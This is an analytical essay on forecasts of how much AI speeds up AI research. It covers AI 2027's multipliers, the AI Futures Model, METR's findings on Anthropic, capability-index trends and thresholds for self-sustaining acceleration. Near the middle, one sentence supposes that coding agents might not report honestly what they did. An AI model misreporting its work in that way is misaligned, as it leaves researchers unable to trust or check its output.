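AI 2027's multiplier of 5 is far above the 1.21 that the earlier conversion of METR's trials gives when coding and debugging take no time. That conversion counts only the working hours that people save, whereas nearly all of the gain in AI 2027's list comes from using chips better. Its multiplier therefore depends on how much compute abundant coding labour can save. Under the earlier compute assumptions, a company would need about 150 times as much labour of every kind to reach a multiplier of 5.

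### Three routes to 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the superhuman researcher's multiplier in three ways.

| Method | Estimate | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply guesses for separate effects | 417 | 130 to 1,900 |
| Build up from polls about compute and skill | 26 | 8 to 139 |
| Adjust interviews about a similar scenario | 24 | 5 to 112 |

The first method takes the list of effects for the superhuman coder and adds further compute savings and two gains in research taste. Thinking more about each experiment gives a factor of 2 to 8, and thinking better gives a factor of 1.5 to 5. The midpoints of the new effects multiply to about 74, not counting the coder's own multiplier.

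Kokotajlo and Lifland discarded the 417 because it felt too high and they considered the other two methods more reliable. A better reason is that people who estimate effects one at a time probably count some gains twice. In the interviews behind the third method, the interviewees' estimates of separate effects multiplied to a 14-fold speedup on average, but their direct estimates of the total averaged 5. The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 also comes from a list of separately estimated effects. If that list overstates the total by the same ratio, the coder's multiplier would be about 2.

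The second method imagines that a company replaces all its researchers with digital copies that work 30 times as fast. Each copy then has a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of its own work. To estimate the effect, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls:

- 185 people on Twitter answered how much faster they would progress with ten times the compute. The median fell in the band from 1.2 to 2 times, towards the high end.
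- Six AI safety researchers on Slack gave a median of 1.18 times for the same question. With a tenth of the compute, they expected to work at 0.6 times their present speed.

Frontier researchers probably depend more on compute, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4. They extrapolated to 0.22 for a thirtieth of the compute, which gives 30 × 0.22, or about 7. They then adjusted this figure in three steps.

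| Change to the scenario | Factor | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | The two polls, adjusted |
| The company has 30 times as many workers | 3 | Brainstorming |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | Survey of eight researchers |
| The copies share blind spots | 0.25 to 0.95 | A guess |
| Result | 26 | |

The eight researchers in the survey worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and were friends of the authors. Their median guess was that a company staffed only with its best people would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed only with median people. A real company already has some of its best people, so the authors credited AI with half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which is √6.25, or 2.5.

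The final multiplier is sensitive to how the poll is adjusted. If Kokotajlo and Lifland had kept the 0.6, the first step would have been about 14 and the final multiplier about 52. Greenblatt's formula, with a labour exponent of 0.55, gives 6.5 for the first step, close to their 7. The lower exponent of 0.32, used for the earlier conversions, gives 3 for the first step and a final multiplier of 11.

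The third method starts from March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of frontier companies. They imagined that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as usual. Their estimates of the speedup in overall progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this mean to get a multiplier for software progress alone, then multiplied by the same 2.5 for skill. The result is 25, and their simulation gives 24.

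They were surprised that the second and third methods agreed so closely. Both methods use the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people, but the estimates still agree without it, at 10.4 and 9.6. Some of this agreement is luck, because the factor of 3 for extra workers could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 6 by their own interval.

The multiplier of 250 is extrapolated from differences between human researchers to an AI beyond the human range. In the survey, choosing experiments well accounted for a 3.25-fold difference between a company of median researchers and one of the best. Squaring 3.25, which doubles the gap on a logarithmic scale, gives 10.6, roughly the tenfold rise from 25 to 250. The multiplier of 2,000 comes from a comparison with the same jump. A survey of human researchers cannot show whether the gains continue that far.

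### A model that calculates the multiplier

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced these hand-picked multipliers with the AI Futures Model. It simulates the research process in a loop:

1. The capability of the current AI determines which coding tasks it can do. People and AI agents together supply the coding labour.
2. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run. Additional coding labour helps less and less as chips become the limit.
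3. Research taste determines how much progress the company gets from each experiment.
4. Experiments and taste together make up research effort, which improves the software. The same effort yields less over time, because ideas get harder to find.
5. Better software and more training compute produce a more capable AI, and the loop starts again.

The multiplier is therefore an output of the model. Suppose AI coding lets a company run 1.5 times as many experiments, and AI judgement doubles the value of each one. Research effort then triples, and with the λ of 0.8 used earlier, the multiplier is 3^0.8, or about 2.4. Someone who thinks this is too high has to dispute one of the two gains or the value of λ.

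This change is also the main reason the speedups before full automation are lower. The earlier forecast assumed that the multiplier would rise smoothly from today's value to that of the superhuman coder. If it rises from 1.1 to 5 and the part above 1 grows exponentially, it reaches 1.63 halfway along the path. But if AI instantly does half of all coding and debugging and none of the other work in the invented research week, the labour multiplier is 1.29 and the progress multiplier is 1.08, because people still do the remaining work and the company has no more chips. Most of the gain then comes late, when AI takes over the last tasks.

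After coding is automated, progress depends mainly on research taste. If AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability can take less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. In Lifland's December 2025 version, 26% of simulations went from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year. He used his own judgement to raise this to 30%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

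Tom Davidson's 2023 model was a forerunner of this approach. It divided software and hardware research into tasks that AI takes over one by one. Davidson estimated the compute needed for full automation by comparison with the human brain, then guessed how much less compute would be needed to automate the first 20% of tasks. With his settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, newer data on compute and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The project's own model uses benchmark trends instead of the brain comparison, and models research taste separately from the number of tasks automated.

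### The August update: doubling the gain from coding

The first version of the AI Futures Model used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding. But nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

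They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Subtracting 1 removes the work that engineers would do anyway, so an uplift of 1.5 means a gain of 0.5. If the present uplift is u, the doubling time is d, and an automated coder has an uplift of U, the time until it arrives is

t = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Other values give quite different dates:

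| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months | Automated coder arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift of 32 for an automated coder | 25 | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 comes from METR's second trial, and the figure of 4 comes from Anthropic's poll about Claude Mythos Preview. The full model's median is 32, but Kokotajlo prefers 20 because the model doesn't account for the possibility that AI could do coding tasks in less efficient ways than people.

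The doubling time is based mainly on two Anthropic surveys. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 with Mythos Preview about seven months later. The gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, rose 12-fold from 0.25 to 3, a doubling every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of the usual trend in capabilities, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the true doubling time was longer.

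These two figures are weak evidence for a growth rate because the first is a median from some of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a broader poll. The AI Futures Project argues that overestimates don't matter much unless they have grown over time. That is true if staff always report twice the real gain, but other kinds of error change the growth rate. If staff always overstate the uplift itself by 20%, the true values are 1.04 and 3.33, and the gain above 1 has grown 56-fold. If the overstatement is as large as in METR's first trial, the first value falls to 0.84, which is a slowdown, so no doubling time exists.

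The update also used a method based on revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extended that curve to the revenue they would expect from a company that had just built an automated coder. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that fit their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own values.

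The AI Futures Project also compared actual progress with its AI 2027 scenario. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the estimate was 70–90%. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder that the scenario places in early 2027 would arrive around the middle of that year. But the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, in the team's grading, AI's speedup of research had reached only 17% of the predicted value. The AI Futures Project attributes part of this gap to its lower estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began.

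### The November update

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed these forecasts within days. METR had found that progress was about twice as fast as before and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation for the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, gives 1.2 and 2.4.

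The 1.7 figure describes overall progress, including growth in compute, so the progress multiplier must be higher. If software accounts for 50–60% of ordinary progress, the multiplier is 2.2 to 2.4. Reaching that would require a labour gain of four to five times with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, or 11 to 15 times with the 0.32 from earlier conversions, unless in the latter case AI also improved the choice of experiments. Lifland and colleagues also stress the distinction between overall progress and the progress multiplier, and they put the speedup five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

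The team's own model had not predicted this speedup. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November. The team looked for the assumption that had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

They then used several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. In this update, the term roughly means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

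| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising uplift per point of capability | July to December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 |

For the last row, the team ran the AI Futures Model many times with different values for its uncertain inputs and discarded the runs that didn't match METR's November estimate. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted arrival moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most runs that match only the November estimate.

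All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Before the METR report, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030, according to a post of his that thezvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

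The February date depends on an unusual set of simulations. In the median run that passes the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, where the models rarely beat a researcher's strong choice. It fits better with preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cites in the August update. In those results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers.

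Other readers think the authors rely too heavily on METR's estimate. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but now thinks that growth in experiment compute probably drove some of the acceleration (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. This could lower the multiplier a great deal. If AI caused 40% of the doubling instead of 80%, the speedup from AI would be 1.32, and the progress multiplier would be about 1.6 if software accounts for half of ordinary progress. Tadepalli also objects that evidence about AI research can't show whether AI will soon surpass experts in other fields, where companies may struggle to collect training data.

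Anthropic's redactions make the dispute hard to settle. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is herself alarmed, thinks the debate most urgently needs much more concrete evidence. Naam bases his doubts on published data from OpenAI and Google, in which agents handle far shorter tasks than forecasts such as AI 2027 predict.

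If the gain from each new agent fades, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, a 1.7-fold speedup measured soon after several strong models arrived could overstate the lasting effect. The AI Futures Model does not include this fading, so in the filtered runs the full 1.7-fold speedup is the starting point for further increases.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he expected, because it already helps more and is improving faster. He is only moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating afterwards with compute fixed. For that to happen, more capable AI has to supply more research labour, the labour has to raise total research effort, and the effort has to produce more capable AI. A large multiplier today is evidence about the first two steps more than the third.

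### Greenblatt's estimates and METR's pilot

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected smaller speedups than the AI 2027 team for most of this period. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), he judged that progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without the large jumps he had thought possible. METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days, compared with 210 historically. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he explained why he thought Anthropic's prediction was unlikely to come true.

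He became more optimistic about the pace in 2026. He had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated it was about 20 times as long. He thought the horizon on tasks picked at random inside AI companies was only a half or a third as long as on METR's suite.

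By August 2026, Greenblatt privately estimated that AI multiplied the labour of AI research by 1.7, a figure that the AI Futures Project published. His exponent of 0.55 converts that to a progress multiplier of 1.34. If software accounts for two thirds of AI progress, as Redwood assumed in its analysis of Mythos Preview, overall progress is 1.23 times as fast. This fits the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to thezvi, he expected for the year. Greenblatt's 1.7 therefore implies a much smaller speedup than the AI Futures Project's November figure of 1.7, which applies to overall progress rather than labour.

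In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Participants estimated how likely the pace of AI progress was to more than triple, and how various test results would change their estimates, such as AI matching top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. The experts gave a 20% chance of a tripled pace by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%.

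If software accounts for half of progress and compute grows as usual, tripling the overall pace requires a multiplier of 5, the value AI 2027 gives to a superhuman coder. The scenario reaches that point in March 2027. The experts gave only a 20% chance that AI would have such an effect even two years later. That looks low given METR's estimate for Anthropic, which already ranges up to 3, but 18 people are too few to show what forecasters in general believe.

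### Measured and judged inputs

The forecasts combine some inputs that people can measure with others that they have to choose.

| Input | Source | How far it is measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Estimates from public data | Measured roughly for the past, guessed for the future |
| Time horizon | METR's task suite | Measured up to about 16 hours |
| Revenue | Company figures and news reports | Measured, but the level that implies an automated coder is a guess |
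| Present uplift | Staff surveys and METR's trials | Partly measured, then adjusted by judgement |
| Effect of less compute | Polls of 185 and 6 people | Judged by the respondents, then adjusted |
| Value of better researchers | Survey of eight people, later a test by P-Zero Research | Mostly judged |
| Uplift of an automated coder | The modellers' estimates | Judged |
| People-only time between milestones | The modellers' estimates | Judged |
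| AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration | METR's reading of internal evidence | Judged |

The measured inputs mostly concern how fast AI is becoming more capable, while nearly all the inputs that convert a capable AI into faster research are based on the forecasters' judgment. Running a simulation thousands of times shows how uncertain the forecasters are about the values they chose, but it can't correct an error they all share.

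The modellers also adjust the model's results. In August, Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. He lowered this to 60% because the model seemed too confident and might have missed a bottleneck. For example, agents might write good code, but researchers might not be able to trust them to report honestly what they did.

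## The measured pace of AI progress as a check

If AI makes research much faster, models should improve faster than they used to, unless something else has slowed progress. Outsiders can test this with public benchmark scores, without relying on polls or company records. But the scores show only how fast models improved, not how fast they would have improved without AI's help.

### A steady rise since 2024

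Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models reach the top of the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one long series, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the parameter a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The formula does not include dates or compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

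The best models' rate of improvement on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in 2024 and has barely changed since. They gained 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 units a year after it, 1.95 times as fast. On the larger scale that Epoch AI publishes, the later pace is about 15 points a year. A more recent Epoch AI estimate, covering September 2024 to September 2026, is 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year.

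AI help probably did not cause the 2024 change. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of that period made software progress only 3–30% faster. Ho and colleagues think reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, probably explain why progress beat the old trend from late 2024, although the break in their data comes some months earlier. Coding agents spread through AI companies in 2025 and 2026, but there was no second visible break in the trend.

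A small multiplier would be hard to detect in the overall pace of AI progress. If software accounts for half of progress, a multiplier of 1.2 raises the overall pace by only 10%, from 15 points a year to 16.5. Epoch AI's estimates differ by almost that much. A multiplier of 2 would raise the pace to 22.5 points a year, which should be easy to see if nothing else changed.

### Three, six or ten times a year

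The index combines gains from software with gains from training compute. Estimates of the software part vary widely:

| Source | Software progress per year | Range | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3x | 1.8x to 5.3x | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6x | 1x to 50x | The most capable models |
| A 2026 estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 10x | Not given | The whole training process |

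The middle estimate comes from comparing models within each of Meta's Llama families. Models in the same family share a training method but differ in size. Within a family, 2.72 times as much compute (a factor of e) raised capability by 0.168 units on average. The most capable models gained 0.297 units a year that compute didn't explain. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take about six times as much compute each year, or e^(0.297/0.168).

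The result depends heavily on the model family. The first Llama models give 5x, Llama 2 gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Ho and colleagues distrust the 20x figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Following the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable ones, gives 9x.

The 3x estimate of the old pace covers only pretraining, so comparing it with the 10x estimate of the new pace doesn't show that software progress has become 2.1 times as fast (ln 10 / ln 3). Another estimate for the whole training process is 3.5x. Some measured progress may also come from larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, rather than from better research.

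The same data give a rough check on the assumption that software accounts for half of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate the overall trend at 0.55 units a year, and the software part, 0.297 units, is 54% of that. But their range for the software part is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so its share could be anywhere from 18% to 91%.

### Why a steady pace can hide AI help

A steady pace of progress would suggest a multiplier of 1 only if companies could have kept it up without AI. Under Jones's equation, maintaining a steady pace takes ever more research effort. Staff and compute both grew quickly in these years, but the multiplier depends on whether they grew quickly enough to sustain the pace without AI's help.

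Suppose software efficiency tripled in each of the last two years, for a ninefold gain. With λ and β both at 1, as in the earlier example, keeping that pace steady required nine times the research effort. Each year, headcount grew 2x to 3x and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3x. With a labour weight of 0.4 and an elasticity of 1, people and chips together supplied between 7.3 and 10.1 times the effort over the two years. If AI gave no help at the start and accounts for the difference between the effort required and the effort supplied, the multiplier is now between 0.9 and 1.2.

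That range is too wide to show whether AI helped, and it shifts a lot if ideas have been getting harder to find at a slightly faster rate. With β at 1.2, keeping a steady pace required 14 times the effort, and the multiplier is between 1.4 and 1.9, even though the trend on the index is the same.

Training data complicate the comparison too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. A company that buys better data can improve its models faster without doing research any faster, and there are hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data.

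### How soon a doubling would show

Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up, the method detected the change within two to three months. However, it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the tests that had none. If an observer starts with a 20% belief that the pace has doubled, an alarm would raise that belief only to 40%, even if the method never missed a real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag periods for closer study.

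Companies can also change the measured pace by delaying releases. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic responded by testing longer before its next release. If every company began testing for two months longer, the first year's measured gain would include only ten months of progress. A true pace of 18 points a year would be measured as the usual 15, which could hide a multiplier of 1.4.

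### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic can examine its models before release and ask the people who built them what caused each improvement. Its safety policy sets a threshold for automated AI research, which covers replacing research staff and a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, an unofficial summary of the company's June 2026 system card, describes this acceleration as a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the pace of progress. One unusually good model wouldn't meet that standard, nor would a doubling from hiring or more chips.

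Claude Mythos Preview illustrates why the cause of faster progress matters. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that model, treats its release as a large jump ahead of the trend. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". This is good evidence that AI didn't invent the main advances, but weaker evidence about the multiplier, because people can test their own ideas sooner when AI writes the code.

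Anthropic also tracks its own version of the ECI, which its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview distinguishes from the public one. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September card, criticises the company for using the ECI trend as a proxy for acceleration.

The later findings were also negative. In June, Anthropic put Mythos 5 on the expected trendline and well below its human engineers. In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and below the threshold for acceleration. The August Risk Report also put the gain at less than a doubling. In September, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1's ability to speed up internal research as "in line with current trends". METR did its own testing and agreed with the June and September assessments.

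A comparison with the current trend can miss gradual change. If each new model makes research 10% faster than it was with the previous model, every model is in line with the trend, but after seven models research runs 1.95 times as fast. Comparing the pace of research with each model to the pace at a fixed date, or to an estimated pace without AI, would avoid this problem.

A negative finding also does not rule out a large multiplier. If the test measures overall progress, half of which comes from software, a company with a progress multiplier of 2.5 would still be below the threshold.

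The newest card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, is the most disputed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the models on 9 November, a few days after METR's assessment of the company. Anthropic again decided that the models didn't cross the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects that METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, possibly up to 3. That estimate was for a later internal model, but he considers it reasonably close in capability to the announced models.

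The AI Futures Project converts METR's numbers into a speedup from AI alone of about 1.7, with a range of 1.2 to 2.4. The central estimate is below a doubling, as Anthropic says, but the range includes 2, so thezvi is right that the evidence doesn't justify much confidence.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI to ask whether self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no growth in staff or chips, could already be under way. It depends on a loop with three links:

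1. **Better software makes AI more capable.** In Epoch AI's data, the index rises by about 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of e. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better software has the same effect, so 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points.
2. **More capable AI adds research effort.** Call the proportional gain per ECI point x. Nobody has measured it.
3. **More research effort improves the software.** With software efficiency and effort both tripling every year, as in the earlier example, the return to research is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

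Progress keeps accelerating if the product of the three is above 1:

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

Each ECI point therefore has to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If AI now multiplies research effort by four, as Anthropic's staff poll about Mythos Preview might suggest, the average gain per point is

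ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

That is 9%, well below the threshold. To reach 15% per point, effort would have had to rise almost 12-fold over the same 16 points.

Even 9% is probably too high. Staff may have overestimated their gains, and the poll concerned their own output, which is only one input to research. Under the usual compute assumptions, four times the labour gives only 1.74 times the effort, which lowers the estimate to 3.5% per point.

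Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating x from spending. Older studies of the trade-off between training and running models imply that one ECI point is worth about 15–30% more AI labour. Multiplying this by the share of the research budget that goes to running AI for research gives x. Even at 30%, x would reach the threshold only if that share were at least half, and no company publishes the share.

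### An average can hide a rising rate

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may have added much more per point than the earlier ones. Suppose the first 12 points raised research effort to 1.5 times its starting level, and the last four raised it from 1.5 to 4 times. The average is still 9% per point, but the gain was 3% per point at first and 25% at the end. If those figures describe labour instead of total effort, the recent gain is about 10% per point, which is below the threshold but much closer to it.

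Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, call the calibration "very loose" in a note and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The threshold is uncertain too. The table compares it with the unadjusted gain of 9% (8.7% before rounding).

| Change to the assumptions | Threshold per ECI point | Does the 9% gain meet it? |
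| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15% | No |
| Software improves 6x a year | 9.4% | No |
| Software improves 10x a year | 7.3% | Yes |
| Software improves 10x a year and effort grows 5x | 10.8% | No |
| Return to research of 1.9 | 8.1% | Yes |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a range of central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9, and the last row uses the top of that range. According to the paper, the gains haven't reached the threshold but are likely approaching it.

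Changing only the rate of software progress from 3x to 10x a year therefore reverses the conclusion. However, 10x fits poorly with the other numbers. At 6.5 points per factor of e, it would add 15 points a year, which would account for the whole measured rise in the index with no contribution from growth in training compute. Threefold progress would add 7 points, about half of the rise. Data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, so 10x remains possible, but the reversal also requires accepting the fourfold gain as a gain in total research effort. At 3.5% per point, no row in the table meets the threshold.

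### Is progress accelerating now?

Naam argues that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to produce an intelligence explosion. The unadjusted calibration gives a much smaller gap, since 15% is less than twice 9%. With the correction for labour's share, the required gain is 4.4 times the estimated one. Gaps of 5 and 10 correspond to labour gains of about 3.4 and 1.9 times, so Naam's range is plausible if Anthropic's staff overestimated their output.

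Amodei takes the opposite view, writing in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI's claim that AI is accelerating its research rests mainly on measures of activity inside the company, such as agents finishing longer tasks and researchers running more experiments. These measures can rise before released models start improving faster, or even if that never happens.

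Naam and Amodei can both be right, because AI can speed up research without making the acceleration self-sustaining.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is harder to reconcile with the steady rise of the ECI. If the whole industry had doubled its pace at the start of June 2026, the index should have risen about 20 points in the 13 months between GPT-5's release and early September, but it rose 17. This is evidence against an industry-wide doubling by then, though a few months of scores aren't conclusive.

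METR studied one company and had evidence about that company's unreleased models, while the index covers public models from every company, which reflect research done months earlier. The difference between narrow and broad skills explains less of the gap between the two results. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate first on tasks that are easy to check, which fits METR's finding about well-specified tasks, but most of the benchmarks in the index also test tasks of that kind.

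The two results should converge in 2027 if METR is right and other companies are like Anthropic. The index would then rise by closer to 30 points a year than 15, unless companies slow their releases. If it stays near 15 and companies haven't slowed their releases, either the acceleration was specific to Anthropic or it faded.

### Data that companies could publish

Better benchmarks wouldn't separate AI help from hiring, chips and harder problems. For that, outsiders need data on what goes into the research. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could release, including:

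| Data | What it would help to estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Whether software improves 3 or 10 times a year |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI | How fast effort grows, and how much AI labour contributes |
| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate | How much progress comes from hiring |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth in effort, by a second method |
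| Randomised trials of more capable models | The gain in productivity from each ECI point |
| The share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution to progress |

METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 was a small version of the proposed trial. Companies already collect some of the other data. Anthropic gave METR unpublished results from its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration as early as the review of its February Risk Report.

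*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures to them and to outside auditors. Confidential reporting would partly address Anthropic's objection that publishing the evidence could help competitors move faster.

Knowing the split of research spending would be especially useful because it affects both sides of the calibration. More spending on agents can raise the contribution of each ECI point, but it also makes total research effort grow faster, which raises the threshold if software progress doesn't speed up too. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute spent on coding agents could therefore strengthen or weaken the case for self-sustaining acceleration, depending on how large that share now is.
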